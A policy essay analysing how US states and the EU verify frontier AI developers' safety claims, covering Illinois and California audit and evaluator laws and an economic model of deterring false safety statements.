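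Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported in April that the two companies were backing competing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes. The bill OpenAI backed would have let laboratories avoid liability in some cases. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, later called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Both companies then endorsed SB 315, and Anthropic claims it was the first laboratory to do so.

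Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, explained OpenAI's reasons. He wanted states to pass similar laws that would together amount to a national standard, a strategy he called "reverse federalism", and he listed independent audits among the standard's core elements. He also warned that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews", which he thought federal experts could do better. An audit by a private firm fits both positions, since it gives Illinois some assurance without requiring state officials to do the technical review themselves.

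Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the public benefit more plainly in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, writing that the state won't have to rely on companies "simply asserting" that they have complied. This is a notable concession from OpenAI, which had asked Newsom a year earlier for a way around most of SB 53.

In its proposal for federal transparency rules, Anthropic had already argued that the law should explicitly forbid a laboratory to lie about compliance with its framework. It also gives a team from METR employee-like access to evaluate its systems, according to an Anthropic update. A company that already gives outsiders access has less to lose from a mandatory audit, and it gains if its rivals have to bear the same burden. This probably partly explains Anthropic's support for mandatory audits, though Anthropic doesn't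 give this reason.

The endorsements may be partly a sign that the audit is weak, since both companies will write the promises that their auditors check. But NetChoice and two other trade groups fought the bill and called its audit requirement premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, so much of the industry evidently expected audits to be a burden.

### Whether an Illinois audit would cover California and New York

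Large AI companies don't build a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as sharing one regulatory template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. So a developer will probably publish one framework and use it everywhere. An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois law would then examine the same tests, approvals and public claims that California and New York leave unchecked.

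The audit report will also be public. If it describes a skipped test, California's attorney general can subpoena the records and sue under SB 53, and New York's can do the same under the RAISE Act. A single breach of a shared framework could violate all three states' laws, with a combined maximum penalty of $3 million if it was the company's first violation in each state. Illinois's audits may therefore supply much of the evidence for enforcing the other two states' laws.

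The coverage would have gaps. A company could lawfully publish a separate, thinner framework for Illinois, though it would have trouble justifying this. The auditor wouldn't have to check whether the framework meets New York's stricter requirement for detail. The audit also wouldn't directly cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the Illinois Act. Models below the computing threshold and developers below the revenue threshold wouldn't be covered.

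Pritzker said before signing the bill that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. A developer can comply with the Act by following a federal law, but only if that law requires equivalent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal law that required only disclosure wouldn't qualify. Congress could still override the audit requirement by preempting state AI laws.

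## The case for evaluators approved or assigned by the state

Illinois requires outside audits of developers, but each developer still picks its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. Some supporters of outside audits think the state should at least approve the auditors. Others think the state should assign them, so that a company can't choose or dismiss the person reading its test records. In September 2026, California passed a law for approving verifiers, though no developer has to use one. On 7 December, a California legislator introduced a bill that would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies.

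### Whom the checker answers to

The state can weaken an auditor's reason to go easy on a paying client by choosing or approving the firm. An evaluator who answers to the state could also tell an official about an alarming finding the same day, whereas an Illinois auditor reports it to the client.

An auditor's independence matters most when a company sees nothing wrong with what it is doing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gives an example from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied its flight-booking program to other airlines. An audit found that the program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president didn't deny this and called the extra business the "competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. An auditor who wanted more work from the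 airline might have been more willing to accept that answer.

The state could license private organizations to do the checking. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. A company could choose the cheapest or most sensible one, but the government would set the results that regulators had to achieve and could revoke the license of any regulator that was too lenient with its clients.

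Anthropic has moved toward supporting mandatory testing, but not toward letting the state choose the tester. According to the committee's analysis, the company expected in 2024 that the law would eventually require third-party testing, but thought it wasn't yet clear what would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. He wanted a qualified third party to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

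Under the legal framework that Anthropic published alongside his essay, the developer would still hire its own evaluator. That evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. This review would go well beyond the compliance opinion that Illinois requires, but the developer could still look for an evaluator likely to agree with it.

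### What SB 813 sets up

Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. The final text gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organizations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An applicant must show the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses.

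An organization can accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. So the developer can still choose and pay its verifier, much as in Illinois. The main difference is that the agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing an organization. It must consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organization's competence. A lenient verifier would therefore risk suspension or removal, as well as the loss of a client.

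The final text of the law defines an independent verification organization as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. This definition puts more emphasis on risk than CIO Dive does in describing these organizations as assessing compliance with state law. An organization doesn't have to conduct compliance audits to register, so a group that mainly runs model evaluations could apply. The drafting is a little awkward, because the same law defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts compliance audits.

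The law also doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. The June 2026 draft that the committee analyzed would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for safety well beyond it. The second set would have covered whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. The final law doesn't create the commission or require anyone to write either set. The agency has to consider existing standards when it decides which organizations to designate, but each applicant proposes its own criteria. Two approved organizations could measure the same model differently, so a developer could hire the more lenient one.

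SB 813 expressly doesn't require developers to get an audit or use a designated organization in order to develop or operate an AI system in California. Earlier drafts gave developers a legal incentive to seek certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that one draft gave developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators dropped both provisions, which resemble the bargain Dean Ball proposed in 2025.

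The remaining case for state designation is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This provision doesn't clearly apply to cases under the false-statement ban, since the attorney general can bring those without alleging any harm. But a state designation would make an evaluator's favorable assessment stronger evidence that a company's claim was reasonable. A developer might also use a designated organization for its Illinois audit, because the designation would help show that the auditor was competent.

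The state may learn little from evaluations under SB 813. Each organization must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, methods, funding and changes to its governance, but it doesn't have to tell them what it found at a particular company. The organization therefore answers to the state for its competence and independence, but its findings can stay with the client.

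### The companion law on AI auditors

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to the Governor of California, it creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organization, supported AB 1405 and SB 813 as "complementary measures".

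An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Such reports could be useful for frontier AI, where a developer's own employees may be the first to notice that an auditor skipped much of the work.

Like SB 813, AB 1405 doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. Its conduct rules apply once somebody hires an auditor to check compliance with California law, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one. But SB 813 and AB 1405 weaken the circular objection about the shortage of qualified auditors, because California is now building the supply first.

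### What the state's November report recommended

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom used an executive order to tell agencies to carry them out faster and to ask a group of experts how to update the state's AI safety laws. The four advisers were Hadfield; Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, both former White House officials; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

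The report recommends compulsory outside testing and baseline standards written by the state, neither of which SB 813 provides. Testers would use those standards to determine what counts as safe enough.

The report also recommends requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents and develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. Under its proposals, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state would need good information to use these powers, because an official who has only the company's word for what a model is doing will struggle to decide whether to shut it down.

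Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### AB 1 and evaluators inside the company

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, less than three weeks after the report came out. Its co-sponsors are Secure AI Project and Encode, two advocacy groups that had worked on earlier AI bills. The bill would rewrite SB 53. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for leaving the public dependent on what companies choose to reveal about their models' escapes and attacks.

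The bill's central change is the embedded evaluator, an independent evaluator whom the state assigns to work inside a large frontier developer. News headlines such as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) use the term "safety auditors", but the bill's term, "evaluator", suggests someone who examines the models as well as the paperwork. A company couldn't replace an evaluator it disliked with a friendlier firm, or end the arrangement the way Anthropic could end METR's access.

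AB 1 would also make developers assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. SB 53 only requires summaries of whatever internal-use assessments they make. Under AB 1, developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. During a crisis, such an order would get officials information much faster than a subpoena, which the company can fight in court.

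AB 1 would bring more companies and models under the law. It would count a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue, so a well-funded new laboratory with no customers would no longer escape the strictest duties. The computing threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a reading of the bill by a blogger who strongly endorses it. That is a tenth of the current threshold and matches what Anthropic has proposed. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He also lists provisions on penalties, compliance and emergency shutdown, and a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

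California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring the bill through his department, a step Mowshowitz says it takes only a handful of times a year. Bonta also enforces SB 53's ban on false statements. He evidently doesn't think the power to sue is enough by itself, though his support for the bill doesn't prove that the ban is failing.

AB 1 is still a bill. California's constitution normally stops committees from hearing a new bill for its first 30 days, so AB 1 can't have its first hearing before early January 2027. A law passed that year would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect sooner. The bill has powerful supporters, including the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, a co-author. But SB 53 also had an audit clause in July 2025, and the clause was gone by September.

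### The same safety claim with an evaluator present

The hypothetical company from earlier wrote, "We tested this model for biological-weapons assistance and found it below our threshold." The model's score was below the threshold by less than the margin of error, and two of the company's biologists disagreed with the conclusion.

An embedded evaluator with good access could attend the committee's meeting, talk to the two biologists that evening and rerun the test before release, whereas an annual auditor might read the minutes a year later. If the finished model scored higher than the half-trained version recorded in the company's files, the embedded evaluator could find out in time to delay the launch.

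The evaluator could also read the draft system card and warn the company in writing that the sentence would mislead people. A company that published the sentence anyway would have trouble arguing that it acted reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general would have a witness and wouldn't need to reconstruct the company's state of mind from emails.

But if the evaluator said nothing, the company could argue that a state-assigned expert had seen the results, read the draft and raised no objection. Evaluators would need to keep clear records of what they had and hadn't reviewed, or their silence could weaken the state's cases.

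All this depends on what evaluators can see and who receives their reports. An evaluator who sees only what the safety team hands over would miss a model running in another department, and a few evaluators can't monitor thousands of employees. Their reports need to reach the Office of Emergency Services, which must judge when an emergency order is justified, and the attorney general, who must prove that a public claim was false.

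### What New York's office could require by rule

New York could perhaps add some verification without a new law, because the RAISE Act's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules about reporting and publication. The office also collects ownership details and confidential risk summaries.

A rule that made every developer hire an auditor would be vulnerable in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on their own. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. Developers could make the same argument against an audit rule, since legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it. The office could reply that the act expressly gives it power to make rules and that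 the subject calls for technical expertise, but the removal of that requirement would weaken its case.

The department does require the largest banks and insurers it supervises to have their security programs independently audited, under its cybersecurity regulation. However, it licenses those companies and has broad powers to examine them, while an AI developer doesn't need a license from the department to operate.

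The office would have a stronger legal basis for requiring evidence than for requiring an auditor. It could require developers to file the test records behind each risk summary, or to state which of their public claims an outsider had checked and how much time and what access the outsider had. Both are ordinary reporting requirements. Officials or their consultants could then compare the records with the published claims. They would be checking the company's own files, not the model, but they might find a copied score or a missing test.

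### Europe and Washington

The European Union has a duty closer to model evaluation. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to test their most powerful models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if a model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

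Developers choose these evaluators, and signing the code is voluntary. But the EU's AI Act, which is binding, backs the code with powers that neither California nor New York has given its officials. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for supplying misleading information in response to a request.

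The US government has also tested models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after they came out. Government testers can bring classified knowledge about weapons that no private auditor has. But these agreements covered the companies' models, not their conduct. The California governor's office describes the federal approach as mostly voluntary.

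| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Must the developer accept one? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yes, every year | Audits start in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The developer, from organizations the state has designated | No | Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria |
| California AB 1 | The state | Yes, if the developer is large | Bill introduced in December 2026 |
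| EU code of practice | The developer | Yes, if it signed the code, with exceptions | Published in July 2025 |
| US agreements of 2024 | A federal institute does the testing | No | Signed in August 2024 |

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that a state can do this work well. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, only to register auditors and hear complaints about them. Embedded evaluators are much scarcer and more expensive to hire, and a laboratory can usually outbid a state for them. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes lawmakers as still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

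But the state could assign people from nonprofits and testing firms and charge developers for their time, so it wouldn't have to employ the evaluators itself. The cost is also small relative to the companies' budgets, since the estimate for AB 1405 is at most a tenth of the yearly research spending that makes a developer large under AB 1. The state has also begun to recruit, and one of the people who wrote the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

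Another of that report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and moves like this add to fears that the industry will capture its overseers. An evaluator who spends a year in a laboratory may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. The state also has reasons to be lenient. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, and their employees and shareholders pay a lot of tax. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies.

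Those engineers may be useful because they know where a rival could hide a bad result. Rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before taking a job at one would reduce the other dangers. A state-assigned evaluator still wouldn't be perfectly independent, but a developer would have to win over the evaluator, the officials who assigned them and possibly an attorney general who wants a high-profile case. In Illinois, a developer only has to find one accommodating firm.

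Companies that worry about leaks from auditors have more to fear from an evaluator with employee-like access, while the public worries that the evaluator's warnings will be kept confidential. Anthropic's proposed framework offers a sensible compromise in which evaluators couldn't copy or reveal confidential information but would otherwise be generally free to publish their concerns, including about how the company treated them.

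Companies also worry about delay, especially if evaluators gain an informal veto over releases. As Bauer-Kahan describes it, AB 1 requires an assessment before use, which isn't the same as requiring permission. Amodei's aviation model would slow companies down more, since the government could block a release. An evaluator already based at the company should cause less delay than an outside firm that has to learn the company's systems each time. Emergency orders carry a different risk, because a mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals and power companies that rely on the model. Officials would need reliable evidence quickly, which is an argument for having evaluators in place beforehand.

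Congress could make much of this irrelevant by overriding state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America. AI companies may object to evaluators assigned by the state, which come close to the technical reviews that OpenAI's Chris Lehane warned states against. But his colleague Jason Wolfe supports AB 1 based on what he has heard about it, Mowshowitz reports.

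Developers could also raise a constitutional objection. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand, without first letting them object to a neutral decision-maker. The courts allow looser rules for closely regulated industries, but the Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four, including firearms dealing and mining. A company could argue that an evaluator assigned by the state is permanently searching it on the state's behalf. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting companies contest particular demands before a judge, but this would give a company with something to hide more time. The problem arises much less directly in Illinois, where the developer hires the auditor, which may be one reason to keep private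 audits even if AB 1 passes.

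## Would a false statement be found, and would the penalty deter it?

The ban on false statements can do an auditor's job only if a company tempted to lie would expect to lose by lying. Economists usually test this with the model in Becker (1968), *Crime and Punishment*, which assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to do better from it than from the lawful alternatives. Becker meant the model to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and white-collar crime, so it should also cover a misleading system card.

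### The deterrence model

Suppose an offender gains an income Y from an offense and has a probability p of conviction, which costs the equivalent of f. Becker wrote the expected benefit as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U is the offender's utility, or how much they value a given amount of money. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − pf.

A company deciding whether to lie about a safety test needs a few more symbols. Let G be the extra profit from lying compared with telling the truth. Let p be the chance that someone finds the lie and the state proves it. If that happens, the company pays statutory penalties F, loses business worth R, and pays investors I. The threat of these losses deters the lie when

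p × (F + R + I) > G

The break-even detection rate is therefore G divided by the total loss. If that rate is above 100 percent, the company profits from lying even if the state always catches it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same rule to companies that hold personal data and concludes that the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. The formula shows why, since doubling the chance of detection (p) doubles the whole expected loss, while doubling the penalty (F) doubles only the part paid to the state.

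### One month's head start

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that counts as a large frontier developer, might find that its new model scores above the danger threshold in its own framework. It could spend a month adding safeguards, or it could falsely report a score below the threshold and release the model now.

If the new model raised that month's revenue by 12 percent, the gain would be $5 million, ignoring the cost of running the model. The 12 percent figure is invented, and the real gain could be much larger or smaller.

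With a single $1 million penalty, the expected cost of lying is $50,000 if the chance of detection is 5 percent, $250,000 at 25 percent, and $750,000 at 75 percent. Even if detection were certain, the company would be $4 million ahead. The company takes in $1 million every seventeen and a half hours. A company with $20 billion in revenue would face the same maximum penalty and take in that much in about 26 minutes.

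The detection rate matters only if the lie is worth less than $1 million. A lie worth $400,000 would break even at a 40 percent chance of detection.

A company may well gain less from lying than it seems, because it has a lawful alternative. It can raise the threshold in its framework, release the model on time, and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. Lying instead would mainly spare it some embarrassment. The ban may therefore deter quite a few lies because companies can openly lower their standards, which keeps their statements accurate without making their models safer.

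### Adding the other losses

The penalty grows if a court counts each statement separately. A company that makes the same false claim in three places could then owe up to $10 million across California and New York, once the New York law takes effect. One investigation would probably uncover all three statements, so the same detection rate applies to the whole amount. However, a judge could set a much lower penalty.

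The company could also lose customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, point out that economists have long regarded reputation as a private way of enforcing promises when no court will. But reputation works best when the customer is the one cheated, and someone who pays for help with spreadsheets gets the same help whether or not the company lied about biological weapons risks.

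The table assumes that if the company were caught making a false statement, it would lose $15 million in business, or 3 percent of its yearly revenue, and pay investors $25 million under securities law. Both figures are invented, as is the $5 million gain.

| What the company loses if caught | Total | Expected loss at 5% detection | At 25% | At 75% | Break-even rate for a $5 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
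| One California penalty | $1 million | $0.05 million | $0.25 million | $0.75 million | None |
| Penalties for three statements in both states | $10 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | 50% |
| One penalty, lost business and investor payments | $41 million | $2.05 million | $10.25 million | $30.75 million | 12% |
| Three statements in both states, lost business and investor payments | $50 million | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | 10% |

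With a 5 percent chance of detection, the lie is profitable in every row. At 25 percent, it is profitable only if the company risks only the statutory penalties.

Once customers and investors react, the size of those penalties hardly matters. A single penalty makes up about 2 percent of the loss in the third row, and raising the penalties tenfold, as in the last row, lowers the break-even rate only from 12 to 10 percent. The statutory penalty matters much more for a privately held company whose customers don't follow safety news, since it may be the only loss the company faces. Even when the penalty is trivial, customers and investors may learn about the lie from the attorney general's case.

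The table's simplifications could overstate or understate deterrence. Each loss has its own probability, because customers can leave over a rumor, while investors often have to prove intent or serious recklessness. The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive whose bonus depends on a March release may not care much about a penalty the company pays three years later.

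### Bigger fines or better detection

Legislators could raise the penalty. If a lie would gain a developer $5 million and had a 5 percent chance of being detected, the penalty would have to be more than $100 million to deter it. With a 50 percent chance of detection, any penalty over $10 million would be enough.

Some economists would base the fine on the harm instead of the gain. The usual rule is to divide the expected harm by the chance of detection. If a lie raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected harm would be $10 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the fine would be $40 million, which is forty times California's maximum for one violation.

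A state could save money by setting very large fines instead of hiring staff to detect false statements, but courts would sometimes fine honest developers. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that audits applicants to catch those who game its selection test, and that sometimes flags an honest applicant by mistake. The harsher the penalty, the more it harms those wrongly flagged. A firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little auditing, while a planner who counts everyone's welfare audits more and punishes less.

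Honest AI companies have a similar reason to prefer frequent checks with moderate penalties. A court could wrongly find a sincere statement unreasonable. A mistaken $10 million penalty would hurt a company with $500 million in revenue, but a mistaken $100 million penalty could stop it from training its next model.

### What an audit changes

An audit raises p, the chance of detection. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor has time to inspect 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 percent chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The chance of finding a particular fault in one audit is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent. Over three yearly audits, the chance is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69 percent.

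The three-year figure assumes that the fault persists and that each audit has an independent chance of finding it. These assumptions fit a weak approval process better than a single false test score. If nobody reopens January's test file in later years, the chance of finding a false score in it stays at 32 percent.

If the state has a 5 percent chance of finding and proving the company's lie without an audit, a yearly audit raises that chance to 1 − 0.95 × 0.68, or about 35 percent. This assumes that the audit works independently of the other sources and that the state proves every case the auditor finds. A 35 percent chance is enough to deter the lie in the last two rows of the table but not in the first two. So if the company worried only about the penalties, an audit would do little to deter this lie, even if a court counted all three statements.

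An 80 percent chance of noticing a fault is also too high for a deliberate lie, because the company would try to hide it. If the auditor notices only 20 percent of such lies in the controls inspected, the combined chance falls to about 13 percent, which barely exceeds the break-even rates in the last two rows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests raising the chance of detection by automating checks and having the auditor focus where faults are most likely. For a frontier developer, an obvious place to start would be any published score close to a danger threshold.

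An employee who makes an honest error, such as copying the wrong score into a system card, thinks the statement is true and so never compares G with p times the loss. Liability can reduce such errors only by giving the company a reason to check its statements more carefully, and that reason may be weak. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a serious copying error, a 5 percent chance that the state would prove it, and a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1,000, which is the most the company would spend on checking the score if it had no other reason to get it right. If the error was reasonable as well as honest, the good-faith exception reduces the expected penalty to zero.

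With $50 million at stake, the company would spend up to $50,000, which would pay for a fairly careful check. But an auditor who traces the published score back to the raw test file can find the error regardless of what the company believed or spent. The company can then correct it without anyone having to prove that it lied. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help people improve safety standards by learning from real results, which would include honest errors.

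### When occasional checks are enough

Checking every claim would be expensive and may not be necessary. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two parties who want to share a risk when only one of them can see the outcome. For example, a borrower knows what its project earned, but the lender can find out only if someone pays for an audit. Among the simplest contracts, the best one sets a fixed repayment. The borrower is audited only if it says it can't pay, because that is the claim a dishonest borrower would make.

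A company gains little by falsely saying that its model tested above a danger threshold. A state with a small budget could therefore accept those statements and check only claims that a model tested below the threshold, where companies have more reason to lie.

Townsend then showed that random audits can be better. If the parties audit every suspicious claim, they can slightly lower the chance of auditing each one without making a lie worthwhile, and they save the cost of the audits they skip. He suggested that audits could become extremely rare if a caught liar suffers badly enough. Tax authorities and bank examiners already choose some audits at random.

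The invented company gives a rough idea of how rare. Let q be the share of reassuring claims that the state checks and d the chance that a check exposes a lie. Ignoring every other way of finding the lie, random checks deter it when

q × d × (F + R + I) > G

If the company would lose $50 million when caught and a check catches a false claim 80 percent of the time, the state has to check just over one claim in eight to deter the lie. If a check catches a false claim only 20 percent of the time, the state has to check more than half. If the company faces only $10 million in penalties, the state has to check about five claims in eight, even with checks that work 80 percent of the time. A single $1 million penalty would not deter the lie even if the state checked every claim and caught every false one.

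Occasional checks are enough to deter deliberate false statements when the checks are accurate, the company would lose a lot if caught, and it can't predict which claims the state will check. They don't do much about honest errors, since an unchecked claim can be wrong even if no one meant to deceive.

Townsend assumed that verification never makes mistakes, and his model has no separate auditor who might want to please a client. *Disputes, debt, and equity* (2019) considers audits that can be wrong. Random checks may still be the best choice when audits are expensive, but the case for them changes when audits are cheap enough. Honest borrowers also prefer smaller penalties for dishonesty when disputes are possible, because they might have to pay one themselves.

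California could try random checks without a new law. Its attorney general can already subpoena records without any sign of wrongdoing, and could announce that the office will request the test files behind one in eight reassuring claims, chosen by lottery. The office would need people who can read the files, and companies could fight the subpoenas in court. Still, this seems like the cheapest way to raise p, and it would show whether the office can use its subpoena power for more than following up tips.

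### Whether safe companies would reveal their records anyway

A well-known argument in economics implies that much of this is unnecessary, because companies with good safety records will publish the evidence without government pressure, and customers will then assume the worst about companies that stay silent.

Suppose five companies have safety grades of 1 to 5, one each, with 5 being the safest, and buyers know the range but not which company has which grade. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every company as a 3, so the company with a 5 publishes its grade to be rated higher. The average of the remaining four is now 2.5, so the company with a 4 publishes too, and then the 3 and the 2. The company with a 1 has no reason to publish, but buyers can infer its grade because it is the only one that hasn't.

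Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument works even with a single seller. In his example, a buyer who is told that a box holds at least six apples should assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

Both he and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), assumed that the seller can hide information but can't lie. In Milgrom's version, a salesman chooses which data to show a buyer but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law requires truth in advertising. The buyer must also be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), a survey of such models, still defines them as models in which sellers provide verifiable information.

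This makes the argument a poor substitute for enforcement. If a company with a grade of 1 can claim a 5 and get away with it, buyers learn nothing from a published 5, and a careful company gains nothing by publishing. The ban on false statements prevents such claims only as well as the state detects them, so the argument works only if p is already high.

Grossman distinguished claims that are easy to check from those that are hard to check. A buyer can confirm a diamond's weight with a scale after the purchase. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to check, even though patients would want to know whether it's true. "We tested this model for biological-weapons assistance and found it below our threshold" is precise enough to be true or false, but a customer can't check it because the evidence is a test that only the company saw, perhaps on a version of the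 model that no customer will use.

Grossman also considered products whose quality is hard to verify but whose failures are easy to see. A car buyer can't inspect every weld but will notice if the car breaks down, so a good carmaker can show its confidence by offering a full warranty. An AI company could similarly promise to pay for any catastrophe its model helps to cause. But a company with $500 million in revenue could not pay for a disaster costing many billions, so its promise would be weak evidence of its safety. Proving that the model helped to cause the disaster might also take years. He warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about its use in policy.

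Even when lying is impossible, people don't always behave as the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory in a laboratory with 324 people in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95 percent of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it. Most senders with a 2 kept quiet, which was their most profitable choice because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

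The players repeated the game 45 times. Their behavior eventually matched the theory in the version where they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Showing players summary statistics about how often senders had disclosed each number didn't have the same effect. Readers of system cards are much closer to the players who got no feedback, since they rarely learn what a company left out.

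Jin and colleagues also describe earlier work on another exception to the theory, in which a seller avoids collecting data so that nobody can demand it later. An AI company that never runs a difficult test has no bad result to hide, and its readers may not know the test exists. SB 53's required risk summaries don't prevent this, because companies can largely choose which assessments to make.

The argument works better for audits than for raw safety claims. The claim "An independent firm with full access examined our tests" is fairly easy to confirm, because the firm can say whether it did. A careful company could invite such a firm, and customers could draw their own conclusions about rivals that refused. In theory, a refusal would reveal that a company is careless, but only to customers who are more suspicious of silence than most people in the experiment were.

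## What the first year of SB 53 shows

SB 53's first eleven months offer some evidence of how likely anyone is to find and prove a false safety claim, a question the economic model leaves open. Nobody has reported a penalty under the law. But a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, California's attorney general has sued the company under older laws, and several incidents show who found out first when a developer's models did something they shouldn't have.

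### What the companies published

SB 53 doesn't make developers register with the state, so there is no official list of the companies that had to publish a framework. Anthropic wrote a new one, its Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect, and posted it on a web portal that made the text hard to download or copy. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, which rates models' dangerous abilities and sets safeguards for those rated High or Critical. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how detailed frameworks need to be as one of the choices facing California.

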